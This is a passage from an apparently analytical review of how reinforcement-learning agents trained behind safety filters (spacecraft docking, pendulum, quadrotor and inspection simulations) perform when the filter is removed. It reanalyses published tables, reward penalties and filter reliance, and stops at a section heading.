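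The evidence for a difference between the algorithms on the pendulum therefore comes from learning speed. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the filter reduced the number of samples PPO needed, while SAC agents trained with a filter and no penalty, or on corrected actions, improved more slowly than unfiltered ones. The theory of action aliasing gives some reason to expect this, because SAC improves its policy by following the critic's slope, which a filter can flatten. But PPO's discount factor of 0 made its learning problem easier than SAC's. The hypothesis that filters suit on-policy learning better is reasonable and has some support from one simple task.

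### Reward shaping and safe exploration

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shaping the reward is generally more important for training than keeping the agent safe while it explores. In their experiments, adding a penalty always gave higher and more consistent learning curves. They also report that a filter can reduce the number of samples an on-policy agent needs, with much larger gains when the agent also gets a penalty.

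In the PPO docking experiments, adding a penalty improved the success rate more than adding a filter did. A penalty without a filter raised it by 43 percentage points in two dimensions and 58 in three. A filter without a penalty raised it by an average of 7 points in two dimensions and 25 in three, excluding the faulty filter. For agents that already had the penalty, adding a filter changed the average by −3 points in two dimensions and +7 in three. Every unfiltered PPO group with a penalty ended with a positive return, while every group without a penalty, whether or not it trained with a filter, ended with a return of −17 or below when tested with the filter off.

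The claim of greater consistency holds for returns, which varied far less between episodes with a penalty, mainly because the agents had stopped speeding. But success rates did not become steadier from one group of ten agents to the next. In two dimensions, the success rates of the four repeats without a filter were about as far apart with the penalty as without it.

The filter made PPO learn faster only in some comparisons. In the explicit simplex experiments, the paper's main example, agents with both a filter and a penalty learned about as fast as agents with the penalty alone. The filter's benefit on docking therefore appears mostly in comparisons with agents that had no penalty.

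The penalty for speeding probably helps the agent learn to dock because, on this task, following the safety rule also helps it reach the goal. An agent that obeys the speed limit throughout its approach arrives at most 0.04 m/s too fast to dock, and one that keeps a small margin below the limit docks successfully. The penalty guides the agent towards the goal on hundreds of steps, while the docking bonus comes only once, at the end. On a task where the safety rule conflicts with the goal, a penalty might teach the agent to avoid the goal altogether.

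SAC did something similar on the docking tasks. Hamilton and colleagues write that its penalised agents quickly converged to optimal performance in the two-dimensional explicit simplex set-up but did not succeed, and they argue from this that a filter is no substitute for a well-designed reward. The agents' performance was not optimal, however. When evaluated without the filter, agents trained with the penalty alone had a final return of −1.5, and those trained with both the penalty and the filter had −5.9, while a clean docking earns about 2.3. The agents had learned to stay in flight without docking, so neither the penalty nor the filter was enough to make up for a reward and settings that didn't suit the algorithm.

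In his dissertation, Hamilton goes further and concludes that the best way to make agents learn safe behaviour is through the reward function. The main limitation, he says, is that a penalty discourages violations only after the agent has committed them, so reward shaping alone cannot protect real hardware during training. Engineers who rely on it have to train in simulation and hope that the behaviour transfers to the vehicle.

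The study measures only how agents perform after training. It does not report how many violations the unfiltered agents committed during training, which are the harm a filter is meant to prevent. Its ranking therefore suits engineers who train in a simulator, where violations do no damage.

The type of safety rule may also matter. Hamilton distinguishes soft constraints, such as speed limits, from hard ones, whose violation is immediately catastrophic, and asks whether training should treat them differently. A deputy that breaks the docking speed limit loses some reward and keeps flying, so a PPO agent can break the rule thousands of times and learn from each violation. If the rule banned collisions, each violation would end the episode, and the agent would have far fewer violations to learn from in the same number of steps.

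## What happens when the filter is removed

Hamilton and colleagues call an agent reliant on the filter if it needs the filter to behave safely and succeed. They test this by comparing its results with the filter on and off. They consider the agent reliant if its return and success rate drop significantly without the filter, and independent if both stay about the same. They give no threshold for a significant drop.

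The Air Force Research Laboratory researchers found that agents trained with a safety filter sometimes become reliant on it. They write that training with a filter always carries this risk. They saw reliance more often with PPO than with SAC, and found it less likely in agents that lose reward when the filter intervenes. Agents trained with a filter but without this penalty are the best starting point for isolating the filter's effect.

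In his dissertation, Hamilton adds that an agent's reliance on the filter matters only where the safety rule conflicts with the best performance. The pendulum task has no such conflict, because a well-balanced pendulum stays far from the 1-radian limit. PPO agents trained on it with a filter and no penalty kept the pendulum up in every test episode, and the filter never intervened. In docking, the fastest approach breaks the speed limit, so a good agent flies close to the limit most of the way. Hamilton argues that such an agent should know how to fly near the limit on its own, because filters usually perform worse than a good controller.

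The definition covers safety, but the test uses success and return, neither of which reliably indicates safety on this task. Counting violations with the filter off measures safety more directly. Hamilton and colleagues leave this count out of their main table on reliance but report it for every docking group in the appendix.

### PPO agents with the filter on and off

The table shows results for PPO agents trained with a filter and no penalty. Interventions were counted in the test with the filter on, and violations in the test with it off. All figures are averages per episode.

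| Task and filter | Success, on | Success, off | Steps, on | Steps, off | Interventions, on | Violations, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | 85% | 83% | 349 | 230 | 242 | 155 |
| 2D explicit ASIF | 96% | 23% | 327 | 137 | 288 | 127 |
| 2D implicit simplex | 92% | 34% | 483 | 176 | 137 | 148 |
| 2D implicit ASIF | 96% | 19% | 329 | 124 | 290 | 115 |
| 3D explicit simplex | 60% | 55% | 280 | 190 | 149 | 134 |
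| 3D explicit ASIF | 68% | 54% | 385 | 162 | 296 | 133 |
| 3D implicit simplex | 50% | 44% | 388 | 215 | 153 | 152 |
| 3D implicit ASIF | 3% | 0% | 727 | 102 | 727 | 90 |

In two dimensions, three of the four groups lost between 58 and 77 percentage points when the filter was removed. In three dimensions, the groups trained with the three working filters lost between 5 and 14. The last row is not evidence of whether agents relied on the filter, because the implicit ASIF was faulty on that task.

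The return often rose rather than fell when the filter was turned off. For the two-dimensional explicit ASIF group, it went from −18.8 to −18.5, although the success rate fell from 96 to 23 per cent. In three dimensions, the return rose for all three working filters. Of the seven groups with working filters, only the two-dimensional implicit simplex group meets both halves of the test. Its return fell from 2.0 to −22.4 and its success rate from 92 to 34 per cent. Hamilton and colleagues use this filter as their main example of reliance.

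### What the ASIF agents had learned

With the filter on, the two-dimensional ASIF agents took 327 and 329 steps on average, about 5 per cent more than the 311 needed to fly straight in from 125 m at the speed limit. The filter changed their commands on 288 and 290 of those steps. The agents pushed towards the chief nearly all the way and relied on the filter to limit their speed.

The agents had learned to brake a little. The speed limit at the edge of the docking zone is slightly above docking speed, so agents that docked 96 per cent of the time must have slowed down the rest of the way themselves.

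With the filter off, the same agents finished in 137 and 124 steps. If they flew straight in from 125 m, they averaged 0.77 and 0.85 m/s, compared with 0.34 m/s for the flight that obeyed the speed limit. They broke the limit on more than 90 per cent of their steps. Light braking just outside the docking zone is enough at 0.24 m/s but does almost nothing at three times that speed, which would explain why so few of them docked. Most of their other episodes presumably ended in a crash. A thrust of 1 N would stop a 12 kg craft moving at 0.8 m/s in about ten seconds and four metres, but the agents had never needed to brake that hard because the filter had always kept them below that speed.

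### Docking often while speeding

In two dimensions, the agents trained with the explicit simplex filter appear independent of it on both parts of the test, since their success rate barely fell when the filter was turned off and their return rose to −18.3. But without it, they broke the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps per episode.

Their return suggests that these agents flew in fast and then braked in time to dock. At a docking rate of 83 per cent, the approach and end-of-episode rewards come to about 2.0, which leaves a deduction of about 0.13 for each step over the limit. By the reward formula, the deputy was about 0.3 m/s too fast on an average such step. Flying that fast, it would cover nearly the whole distance to the docking zone in 155 steps. The remaining 75 or so steps would be the first seconds of acceleration and a slow finish at the edge of the zone.

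These agents are reliant by Hamilton and colleagues' definition, because they need the filter to behave safely. An engineer who looked only at the docking rate would wrongly conclude that the filter could be removed. The paper states that explicit simplex trains agents that don't depend on the filter for safety. That is true of agents that also had a penalty in training, but not of these.

It is unclear why the explicit simplex agents learned to brake at the end and the ASIF agents did not. The explicit simplex agents may have had more practice, since they flew on their own commands for about 107 steps per episode, compared with about 40 for the ASIF agents. But practice can't be the whole reason, because the implicit simplex agents were in control for about 346 steps and docked only 34 per cent of the time without the filter.

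### Agents that never trained with a filter

Hamilton and colleagues' main figure on reliance compares agents trained with the filter to agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter. The penalty-trained agents did equally well with the filter on or off. But the two groups differ in both the filter and the penalty, so isolating the filter's effect requires a comparison with agents trained with neither, which Hamilton and colleagues also tested with the filter on and off.

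The table compares the two kinds of PPO agent, neither of which had a penalty, and omits the faulty three-dimensional implicit ASIF. The drop is how many percentage points the success rate fell when the filter was turned off.

| Task and filter | Drop, trained with filter | Drop, trained without | Violations, trained with filter | Violations, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | 2 | 12 | 155 | 132 |
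| 2D explicit ASIF | 73 | 24 | 127 | 126 |
| 2D implicit simplex | 58 | 47 | 148 | 144 |
| 2D implicit ASIF | 77 | 29 | 115 | 144 |
| 3D explicit simplex | 5 | 5 | 134 | 154 |
| 3D explicit ASIF | 14 | 16 | 133 | 175 |
| 3D implicit simplex | 6 | 8 | 152 | 149 |

Agents trained without a filter also did worse when tested without one. In the two-dimensional implicit simplex set-up, their success rate fell from 73 per cent with the filter to 27 per cent without it, and their return fell from 1.7 to −22.1. The test would therefore class them as reliant on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues write that reliance can form only in an agent trained with a filter. That is true if reliance means something the agent learned, but then a drop in performance is not enough to show it.

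In three dimensions, docking success drops by almost the same amount when the filter is removed, whether or not the agents trained with it. In two dimensions, the drops for the ASIF groups are about 50 points larger if the agents trained with the filter, mostly because those agents did better in the tests with the filter on. They docked in 96 per cent of those episodes, compared with 61 and 49 per cent for agents that had never trained with it. With the filter off, they docked in 23 and 19 per cent, compared with an average of 33 per cent for all 40 agents that trained with neither filter nor penalty, but groups of ten agents can easily differ by that much by chance. Training with an ASIF clearly taught the agents to fly with it, but there is no good evidence that it made them worse at docking without it.

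The violation counts are similar for agents trained with and without a filter. In two dimensions, agents that trained with a filter broke the speed limit on 115 to 155 steps per unfiltered episode, and those that trained without one did so on 126 to 144. In three dimensions, the ranges are 133 to 152 and 149 to 175, respectively. Most of the unpenalised agents had never learned the speed rule, whether or not they trained with a filter.

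Agents trained with a filter spent a larger share of their flight over the speed limit. In two dimensions they exceeded it on 67 to 93 per cent of their steps, compared with 37 to 51 per cent for agents trained without one. Part of the difference arises because only the agents trained without a filter commonly stayed in the arena for hundreds of steps without docking. Their episode lengths have standard deviations of 256 to 394 steps, compared with 32 and 36 for the two ASIF groups. Nearly every agent trained with an ASIF learned to head for the chief.

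### Why speeding pays without a penalty

Suppose an agent starts 125 m from the chief, and its rewards are discounted to the start of the episode by PPO's factor of 0.988633 per step. If it flies at the speed limit and docks after 311 steps, the approach reward is worth about 0.42 and the docking bonus about 0.03, for a total of 0.45. If it flies at a steady 0.77 m/s, the ASIF agents' average speed with the filter off, and brakes in time to dock, the approach reward is worth about 0.67 and the bonus about 0.21, for a total of 0.88. If it doesn't brake and crashes, its total is still about 0.46.

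Without a penalty, a fast crash earns as much reward as a perfect docking within the speed limit, and a fast docking earns nearly twice as much, so an unfiltered agent has every reason to speed. A filtered agent can't speed, but pushing against the filter isn't penalized and moves the agent along the limit, which is the fastest route available. Neither agent earns more reward by learning where the limit is.

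This also fits Hamilton's point about the pendulum, where the reward and the safety rule both favour staying upright, so the agent learns to follow the rule by pursuing the reward.

### SAC agents without the filter

The evidence that reliance is more common with PPO than with SAC is weak. SAC agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked in at most 8 per cent of episodes with the filter on, so their success rate could barely fall when it was removed. Their return fell in all eight docking set-ups, by between 9 and 50 points, while the PPO agents' return fell by more than a point in only two. This makes the SAC agents look more reliant, but SAC agents trained with neither filter nor penalty also lost between 6 and 46 points in all eight set-ups, so the drops in return again mostly reflect a rule that the agents never learned.

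Episode length is more informative. SAC's bonus for randomness rewards staying in flight, and agents trained with neither filter nor penalty learned to do this. In the two-dimensional tests without a filter, they averaged between 891 and 963 of the 1,000 possible steps. Agents trained with a filter averaged between 944 and 989 steps with it on, but only between 374 and 640 with it off. Fewer than 1 per cent of their episodes ended in a docking, so they were crashing or leaving the arena.

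In two dimensions, SAC agents that trained with a filter did worse without it than agents that had never had one. The filter had kept the deputy slow enough to stay in the arena, so the agents had no need to learn this themselves. The gap also appears with explicit ASIF in three dimensions, where agents trained with the filter averaged 569 steps and those trained without one averaged 855, but it is small for the two three-dimensional simplex filters. This is the clearest sign in the unpenalised docking results that agents learned to rely on a filter, although Hamilton and colleagues thought SAC was less prone to this. But the agents relied on it to stay in the arena, not to dock, which they hardly ever managed.

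### Chance and the random seed

Hamilton and colleagues say that whether an agent becomes reliant on the filter depends on its random seed, and that different seeds would probably have changed which agents did. Their paper is inconsistent about how many agents became reliant. The caption of the figure on implicit simplex in two dimensions says that all the agents trained with the filter learned to depend on it, while the text says that not all agents in the affected groups did. The standard deviations of the success rates don't resolve this, because they don't show how individual agents performed.

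The standard deviations of the violation counts limit how much the agents in a group can have differed. If one of the ten agents in a group never broke the limit, the standard deviation over all the episodes would be at least a third of the average, even if the other nine behaved identically. For explicit simplex in two dimensions, the average is 155 violations and the standard deviation is 43, which is less than a third. All ten agents must therefore have broken the limit, and by the same reasoning each must have averaged at least about 27 violations per episode. The minimum is about 68 for the two-dimensional explicit ASIF group and about 40 for the two-dimensional implicit ASIF group.

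In the other four groups with working filters, the spread is wide enough that some agents may have obeyed the speed limit without the filter. In two dimensions, at most three agents trained with implicit simplex could have done so. In three dimensions, the maximum is two with explicit simplex, one with explicit ASIF and one with implicit simplex. At least 63 of the 70 agents therefore broke the limit regularly without the filter, and all 70 may have.

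Chance had little effect on whether an unpenalised agent learned the speed rule, but much more on whether it docked. Hamilton's dissertation lists the ten seeds, but neither it nor the paper gives results for each agent, so readers can't tell from the tables which seeds produced agents that docked.

### If the filter stays on

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, acknowledge that an agent may come to depend on a filter and do badly without it, but they do not regard this as a problem because they assume that the filter stays on after training. They worry instead that a controller designed without regard to the filter may keep attempting actions that break the limits. The filter then keeps stopping it, which makes its movements jerky and inefficient. An agent trained with the filter practises on the system it will control.

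In tests with the filter on, agents that had trained with it docked more often than agents that had trained with neither filter nor penalty. This held in all seven set-ups with a working filter, by between 15 and 47 points. The result is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which also requires the filter to stay on.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robot policies for competitive games, presents using the same filter in training and deployment as essential. It argues that a policy that experiences the filter's interventions during training learns to cooperate with it and chooses strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The docking agents cooperated only in a loose sense. The ASIF overrode them on 88 per cent of their steps, because on this task being overridden had no downside and pushing against the filter was the quickest way to dock.

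An agent that relies on a filter this heavily is also exposed to the filter's errors. With explicit ASIF on in two dimensions, the unpenalised agents should have had a return of about 1.9, given how often they docked and how often the filter intervened. Their actual return was −18.8, which implies that the simulation counted the deputy as speeding on roughly 200 of its 327 steps. The excess was probably tiny, but if the limit were a hard one, such as a wall, even a small, constant excess could be serious. An agent that stayed clear of the limit by itself would rarely have this problem.

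### A cleaner test of reliance

The drop in performance when the filter is turned off depends on how much the filter helps any agent, how well the agent has learned to work with it, and whether training with it has made the agent perform worse without it. Only the last is the reliance that worries engineers. Researchers can measure it by turning the filter off and checking how much worse agents trained with the filter do than agents trained on the same reward without it. The study's data allow this comparison, which shows no clear reliance in the PPO agents but does show it in the two-dimensional SAC agents.

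A new experiment could improve on it by counting violations in both tests, instead of interventions in one and violations in the other, using the same speed limit for the filter and for the count, and reporting the results for each agent. It would also need more agents. In two dimensions, the success rate varies from one group of ten unpenalised agents to another with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the difference between two such groups has a standard deviation of about 17 points. For a loss of 20 points to be two standard deviations from zero, each group would need about 30 agents.

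The test should also separate agents that haven't learned the speed limit from agents that can't recover after breaking it. An agent trained with the filter on never flies above the limit, so when it first does so with the filter off, its network is responding to speeds it never saw in training. Its behavior from then on may be poor evidence of what it learned. Researchers could instead switch the filter off in mid-flight, with the deputy 50 m from the chief and just under the limit, and record whether the agent's next command would take it over. Repeating this from many positions and speeds within the limit would show directly how much of the speed rule the agent had learned.

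## Penalising the agent when the filter steps in

Hamilton and colleagues credit the intervention penalty with making agents less likely to rely on the filter, but it worked with only some filters. In three of the seven docking set-ups with a working filter, PPO agents trained with this penalty still broke the speed limit on about 150 steps per episode once the filter was off. This is probably because the simulation seems to have applied a second, much larger penalty in some set-ups and hardly at all in others.

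### What each penalty costs

The two penalties are 0.001 for each intervention by the filter and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit. Agents trained with a violation penalty and no filter can receive only the speeding penalty. The paper is ambiguous about agents trained with both a filter and a penalty. The reward table lists both penalties for the configurations with a penalty, but the text says that training with a filter cannot include a penalty for violations, because the filter doesn't allow any. With a perfect filter, this contradiction would not matter, since the speeding penalty would never apply.

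The agent receives a reward of 0.0125 for each metre of approach. The penalty for an intervention cancels the reward for 0.08 m, so on a one-second step, an intervention must add at least 0.08 m/s of closing speed to offset its penalty. The penalty for a step over the speed limit cancels the reward for 8 m, so speeding would have to add 8 m/s. The speed limit inside the arena is never more than 0.61 m/s.

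If the filter intervenes on every step, the penalty removes about a fifth of an agent's return over a whole flight. From 125 m, with PPO's discount factor, the return falls from about 0.45 to about 0.36. An agent that flew at 80 per cent of the limit and never triggered the filter would also earn about 0.36.

The penalty therefore favours obeying the speed limit without the filter's help only if the agent can keep its speed in the top fifth of the permitted range, while that limit falls as it approaches. A slower agent would do better by relying on the filter. The agents that learned to obey the limit averaged about 0.15 m/s, which is worth only about 0.16 by the same calculation. Flying near the limit is also hard during training, when a random push of 0.5 N changes the deputy's speed by 0.04 m/s in one step.

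On the pendulum, each intervention subtracts 1 from a reward of at most 5 per step. This penalty made no measurable difference there, because the filter had almost nothing to correct by the end of training.

### PPO agents trained with a filter and a penalty

The table gives per-episode averages for the seven docking set-ups with a working filter. "On" and "off" indicate whether the filter was active during the test.

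| Task and filter | Success, on | Success, off | Return, on | Return, off | Interventions, on | Violations, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | 88% | 89% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2D explicit ASIF | 93% | 80% | 1.8 | −15.3 | 199 | 153 |
| 2D implicit simplex | 73% | 46% | 1.8 | −18.0 | 108 | 148 |
| 2D implicit ASIF | 95% | 77% | 2.0 | −15.9 | 205 | 156 |
| 3D explicit simplex | 94% | 93% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 |
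| 3D explicit ASIF | 89% | 89% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 65 | 6 |
| 3D implicit simplex | 89% | 92% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 1 |

In three dimensions, the penalty mostly eliminated the agents' reliance on the filters. Agents trained behind these filters without a penalty broke the limit on 133 to 152 steps per unfiltered episode, compared with one to six steps for those trained with it. Some reliance remained in the explicit ASIF group, which averaged six violations per episode, while agents trained on the penalty alone averaged about one. The standard deviation for the ASIF group is nearly twice its average, so a minority of episodes must account for most of its violations.

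In two dimensions, only the agents trained with explicit simplex learned to obey the limit. The violation counts in the other three groups vary too little for any agent to have obeyed it throughout, so all thirty agents in those groups broke it.

These three groups are the clearest case of reliance among the study's PPO agents. Agents trained with the speeding penalty and no filter broke the limit about once per episode. Adding a filter to that training raised this to about 150 times per episode, so the filter kept them from learning a rule they would otherwise have learned.

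With the filter off, the two-dimensional ASIF groups trained with the penalty docked 57 and 58 percentage points more often than the groups trained behind the same filters without it. They also exceeded the speed limit by less. Judging from the returns, they were about 0.13 m/s over the limit on an average violating step, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.6 m/s for the agents trained without the penalty. They were slow enough to brake in time for most dockings, but their violations per episode did not fall because they flew for more than twice as many steps.

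Implicit simplex agents gained less. Their average excess speed fell from about 0.6 to 0.3 m/s, and their docking rate with the filter off rose from 34 to 46 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Which penalty the agents paid

If the simulation counted a deputy held exactly at the limit as speeding during training, as it seems to have done in the tests, a penalised agent trained with explicit simplex lost about 0.101 per intervention instead of 0.001. Hamilton and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but it would explain why agents in two dimensions learned the rule with explicit simplex and not with implicit simplex.

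The paper's tables allow a test of this explanation. A filtered return below about −3.3 must include the speeding penalty. Agents trained with a filter but no penalty for triggering it show how reckless flying scored with each filter active, and penalised agents probably flew similarly early in training. If the explanation is right, strongly negative returns in the "no penalty" columns below should correspond to few violations in the "penalty" columns.

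| Task and filter | PPO: return, filter on, no penalty | PPO: violations, filter off, penalty | SAC: return, filter on, no penalty | SAC: violations, filter off, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D explicit simplex | −22.5 | 1 | −14.6 | 59 |
| 2D explicit ASIF | −18.8 | 153 | −0.1 | 283 |
| 2D implicit simplex | 2.0 | 148 | 0.5 | 341 |
| 2D implicit ASIF | −17.5 | 156 | 0.0 | 320 |
| 3D explicit simplex | −24.5 | 1 | −56.3 | 36 |
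| 3D explicit ASIF | −35.8 | 6 | −14.5 | 270 |
| 3D implicit simplex | −33.3 | 1 | −56.7 | 26 |

Five of the seven PPO rows fit this explanation. The filtered return was positive only with implicit simplex in two dimensions, where agents could have incurred little more than the penalty for triggering the filter, and they did not learn the rule. The two-dimensional ASIF rows do not fit, because agents there received the speeding penalty and still broke the limit about 150 times per episode.

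The SAC agents provide a second check, and six of their seven rows fit the pattern. In the three set-ups where the filtered return was close to zero, the penalised agents broke the limit on 283 to 341 steps per episode, about as often as SAC agents trained without a penalty. In the three simplex set-ups where the speeding penalty was triggered, violations fell from 398–489 to 26–59. The exception is again an ASIF, in three dimensions.

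A difference between the filters may explain the ASIF exceptions. Explicit simplex puts the deputy at the limit whenever it intervenes, so an agent can avoid the speeding penalty only by never triggering the filter. An ASIF slows the deputy's approach to the limit, and the simulation presumably counts speeding only when almost no margin remains. An agent can then avoid the speeding penalty by easing off slightly, even if the filter is still modifying its commands.

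The two-dimensional PPO agents seem to have learned to ask for less thrust while still relying on the filter to stay within the limit. With the ASIF on, they hardly ever exceeded the limit, but the filter still changed about 200 commands per episode, for a total penalty of 0.2. The average correction was under 0.3, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for agents trained without the penalty.

The three-dimensional results need a separate explanation, because the simplex filters there hardly intervened on the penalised agents. The unpenalised returns suggest that those filters enforced a looser speed limit than the one used to count violations. If so, agents could break the counted limit, receive the speeding penalty and learn from it much as unfiltered agents do. The disappearance of reliance on the filter in three dimensions would then be weak evidence about the effect of the intervention penalty.

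The same results suggest that the simulation did apply the speeding penalty in training, despite the paper's statement that a filter rules it out. The penalty for triggering the filter could, on its own, teach agents to stay under the filter's looser limit, but it gives them no reason to stay under the tighter one. These agents broke the tighter limit only about once per episode.

This account is inferred from averages, and the filters differ in other ways that may matter. If it is right, part of explicit simplex's advantage comes from how the simulation treats a deputy exactly at the limit, rather than from the more varied experience that Hamilton and colleagues credit. Lowering the limit that explicit simplex enforces by 0.01 m/s would separate the two explanations. The filtered deputy would stop incurring the speeding penalty, and the agents should become about as reliant on the filter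 as those trained with implicit simplex. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each intervention by implicit simplex should make its agents less reliant.

### How large the penalty should be

Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size on reliance for future work, but the reward values allow a rough estimate for docking. If the penalty were about 0.003 instead of 0.001, an agent that pushed against the filter all the way from 125 m would earn no more reward than the agents that learned to fly slowly within the speed limit. At about 0.005, which is still only a twentieth of the smallest speeding penalty, it would earn no net reward.

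The right penalty depends on how often the filter interrupts safe flying, so 0.005 per step would suit explicit simplex better than an ASIF. Agents that had learned the speed limit without a filter hardly ever exceeded it, yet they triggered the two-dimensional explicit ASIF on about 135 steps per episode. At that penalty, they would lose 0.68 from a return of at most about 2.3.

Hamilton and colleagues, from the same AFRL group, returned to the docking task in 2024 but left the reward function outside the scope of their paper. They added the agent's speed and the speed limit at its current position to its inputs, whereas the 2022 agents had to work out both from position and velocity. This should make it easier for an agent to stay just below the limit, which a small penalty encourages.

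Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did vary the size of the penalty. They trained PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor around a figure of eight, with five random seeds per setting. The permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would break the rules, as the fastest approach does in docking. When the filter changed a command, the agent's reward fell by α times the squared size of the change. The tracking reward was at most 1 per step, or 250 per flight. The returns below leave out the penalty.

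| Penalty weight α | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With the filter on, the return hardly depended on the penalty weight α. With it off, the agents trained with the two smaller weights could barely follow the path, while those trained with the two larger ones tracked it as well as they had with the filter on. The best weight with the filter on, α = 1, was therefore a poor choice for flying without it, and an engineer who tuned the penalty with the filter always on would not notice the problem.

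Good tracking did not ensure safety, as every group in the quadrotor study broke the constraints when the filter was off, including those trained with the largest penalty. Violations did fall as α rose. At α = 10, the standard deviation of the return was 50 with the filter off and 14 with it on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even for agents trained with a penalty. Their values of α do not carry over to docking because α multiplies squared changes in rotor thrust.

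The quadrotor study also criticises constant penalties, which an earlier AFRL docking paper used too, because they ignore how unsafe the proposed command was. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work by Markgraf and Althoff (2023), in which agents with a penalty proportional to the correction often outperformed those with a constant penalty or none. In the docking example, where the filter allows 0.22 N, a penalty proportional to the square of the correction would be 95 times as large for a 1 N command as for a 0.3 N command.

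*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the distance between the two commands instead of its square. This pulls the agent towards the safe command equally strongly however small the correction, whereas the pull of a squared penalty fades as the agent's command approaches the safe one. Like Hamilton and colleagues' penalised configuration, the method stores the agent's own command for training the policy. It uses the filtered command only to learn how the vehicle moves.

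A much harsher option is to treat an intervention as the end of the episode. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) let a backup policy steer the vehicle to safety, but the learning algorithm records a reward of −1 and nothing for the rest of the episode. They prove that if an agent's return is within ε of the best possible in this modified problem, then without the filter it is as safe as the backup policy, to within ε. In simulated robotics tasks with PPO, their agents performed well without the filter and had far fewer unsafe episodes in training than agents trained with standard safe-learning methods.

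The drawback is that the agent never learns from anything after the first intervention. Wagener and colleagues show that the possible loss of performance grows with the probability that the filter would override the best policy. On the docking task, their rule would therefore suit a filter that rarely interrupts flight within the safety limits, such as explicit simplex. With an ASIF that trims ordinary acceleration, most episodes would end near the start.

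Large penalties can also slow learning when no filter is used. *ROSARL* (2023) varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid world from 0 to −5. The agent learned more slowly with large penalties, but small ones left it with an unsafe policy. When the agent's movements were more random, it needed a larger penalty to avoid the lava.

The trigger for the penalty may matter as much as its size. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) trained simulated vessels with a filter active for a million steps, then tested them with it off in 100 environments with fixed obstacles. With no penalty, 23 per cent of episodes were free of collisions. A penalty for triggering the filter raised that to 94 per cent. A penalty only for collision risk, which the simulation computed from the vessel's distance sensors, did better still. Similarly, in the docking experiments, PPO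 agents learned the speed limit most reliably when the penalty was for speeding itself.

Another approach trains the policy directly on the filter's behaviour. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three agents had to reach their goals among four obstacles. After training with SAC, they collided in 98.3 per cent of episodes when the filter was off, which the paper attributes to action aliasing. Adding a training term that made the policy imitate a filtered controller removed the collisions in that setting. The weight on this term involves a trade-off similar to the one for penalties. Reducing it relative to the reward raised the share of agents that reached their goals from 93.2 to as much as 97.9 per cent, but led to more collisions when the researchers tested the same policies with 16 agents.

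## The same comparison on other tasks and by other groups

The docking results come from one task with one main safety rule, and an unpenalised agent reaches the chief sooner if it breaks that rule. Other researchers have trained agents with safety filters active using different vehicles, rules and algorithms, and their results help show which findings are specific to docking. Most of these studies compare learning speed and final performance with the filter on. The clearest test with the filter off comes from a study of small drones.

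### Spacecraft inspection under nine safety rules

Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, who co-wrote the ablation study, also took part in a later AFRL-led experiment on a harder space task. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained a deputy to inspect a passive chief instead of docking with it. The deputy has the same 12 kg mass, orbit and 1 N thrusters as in Dunlap and colleagues' docking simulations. It also has to turn to point its sensor, so it moves along three axes and rotates about three.

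The chief is a sphere of 10 m radius with 100 weighted points on its surface, and the weights add up to 1. The deputy inspects a point when the point is sunlit and in the sensor's view, and succeeds once it has inspected points with a total weight of 0.95. Sunlight takes half an orbit to reach the far side, so even a perfect agent needs about 3,000 seconds.

The agent gains reward for each newly inspected point and loses a little for using fuel and for turning. It loses 1 if it crashes, flies out of bounds or runs out of power. It gains 1 for finishing on a path that would stay clear of the chief for two days without thrust, and loses 1 for finishing on any other path. The reward does not penalise speeding or interventions by the filter.

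The filter is an ASIF with barrier constraints for nine safety rules. With that many rules, there may be no command that satisfies all of them, and the quadratic program then has no solution. Dunlap and colleagues therefore added slack variables, which let the filter break a rule slightly in exchange for a very large penalty in the optimisation. Only the rule against colliding with the chief has no slack variable.

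The table lists each rule and the percentage of time steps in which the final agents broke it. The agents in the last column trained and flew with the filter, and those in the column before it trained and flew without one.

| Rule | Limit | Broken, no filter | Broken, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the chief | at least 15 m | 0.144% | 0% |
| Speed near the chief | 0.2 m/s + 7.5n × distance | 4.242% | 0.001% |
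| Staying in the area | within 800 m | 0.003% | 0% |
| No collision if the thrusters fail | for the next 500 s | 0.989% | 0% |
| Speed along each axis | 5 m/s | 0% | 0.207% |
| Angle between sensor and Sun | at least 40° | 0.496% | 0% |
| Temperature of one side | at most 10 °C | 0% | 0.007% |
| Battery charge | at least 1 kJ | 0% | 0% |
| Turning rate on each axis | 2° per second | 0% | 0% |
| Any rule | | 4.736% | 0.215% |

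The figure for speed along each axis is the sum of the three axes.

### Running the filter faster than the agent

In the docking study, the agent and the filter both acted once a second. The inspection agent picks a command every 10 seconds, which shortens each episode to about 300 decisions and gives it more varied experience for the same number of training steps. The filter still runs every second, because a single 10-second command could take a resting deputy past the speed limit. A push of 1 N for 10 seconds changes the deputy's speed by 0.83 m/s, and the limit at 50 m is 0.59 m/s.

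The filter checks the agent's command in the first second after a decision, then checks its own previous output in each of the next nine. If it cuts a push from 1 N to 0.1 N, the deputy keeps pushing at 0.1 N or less until the agent chooses again, even if the limit would by then allow more. If the filter adds a braking thrust, that thrust continues until the agent's next command or until the filter changes it.

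The algorithm, PPO, stores the agent's own command even when the filter changes it. This corresponds to the docking study's setup with a filter and no penalty.

### Fuel, time and safety in the inspection results

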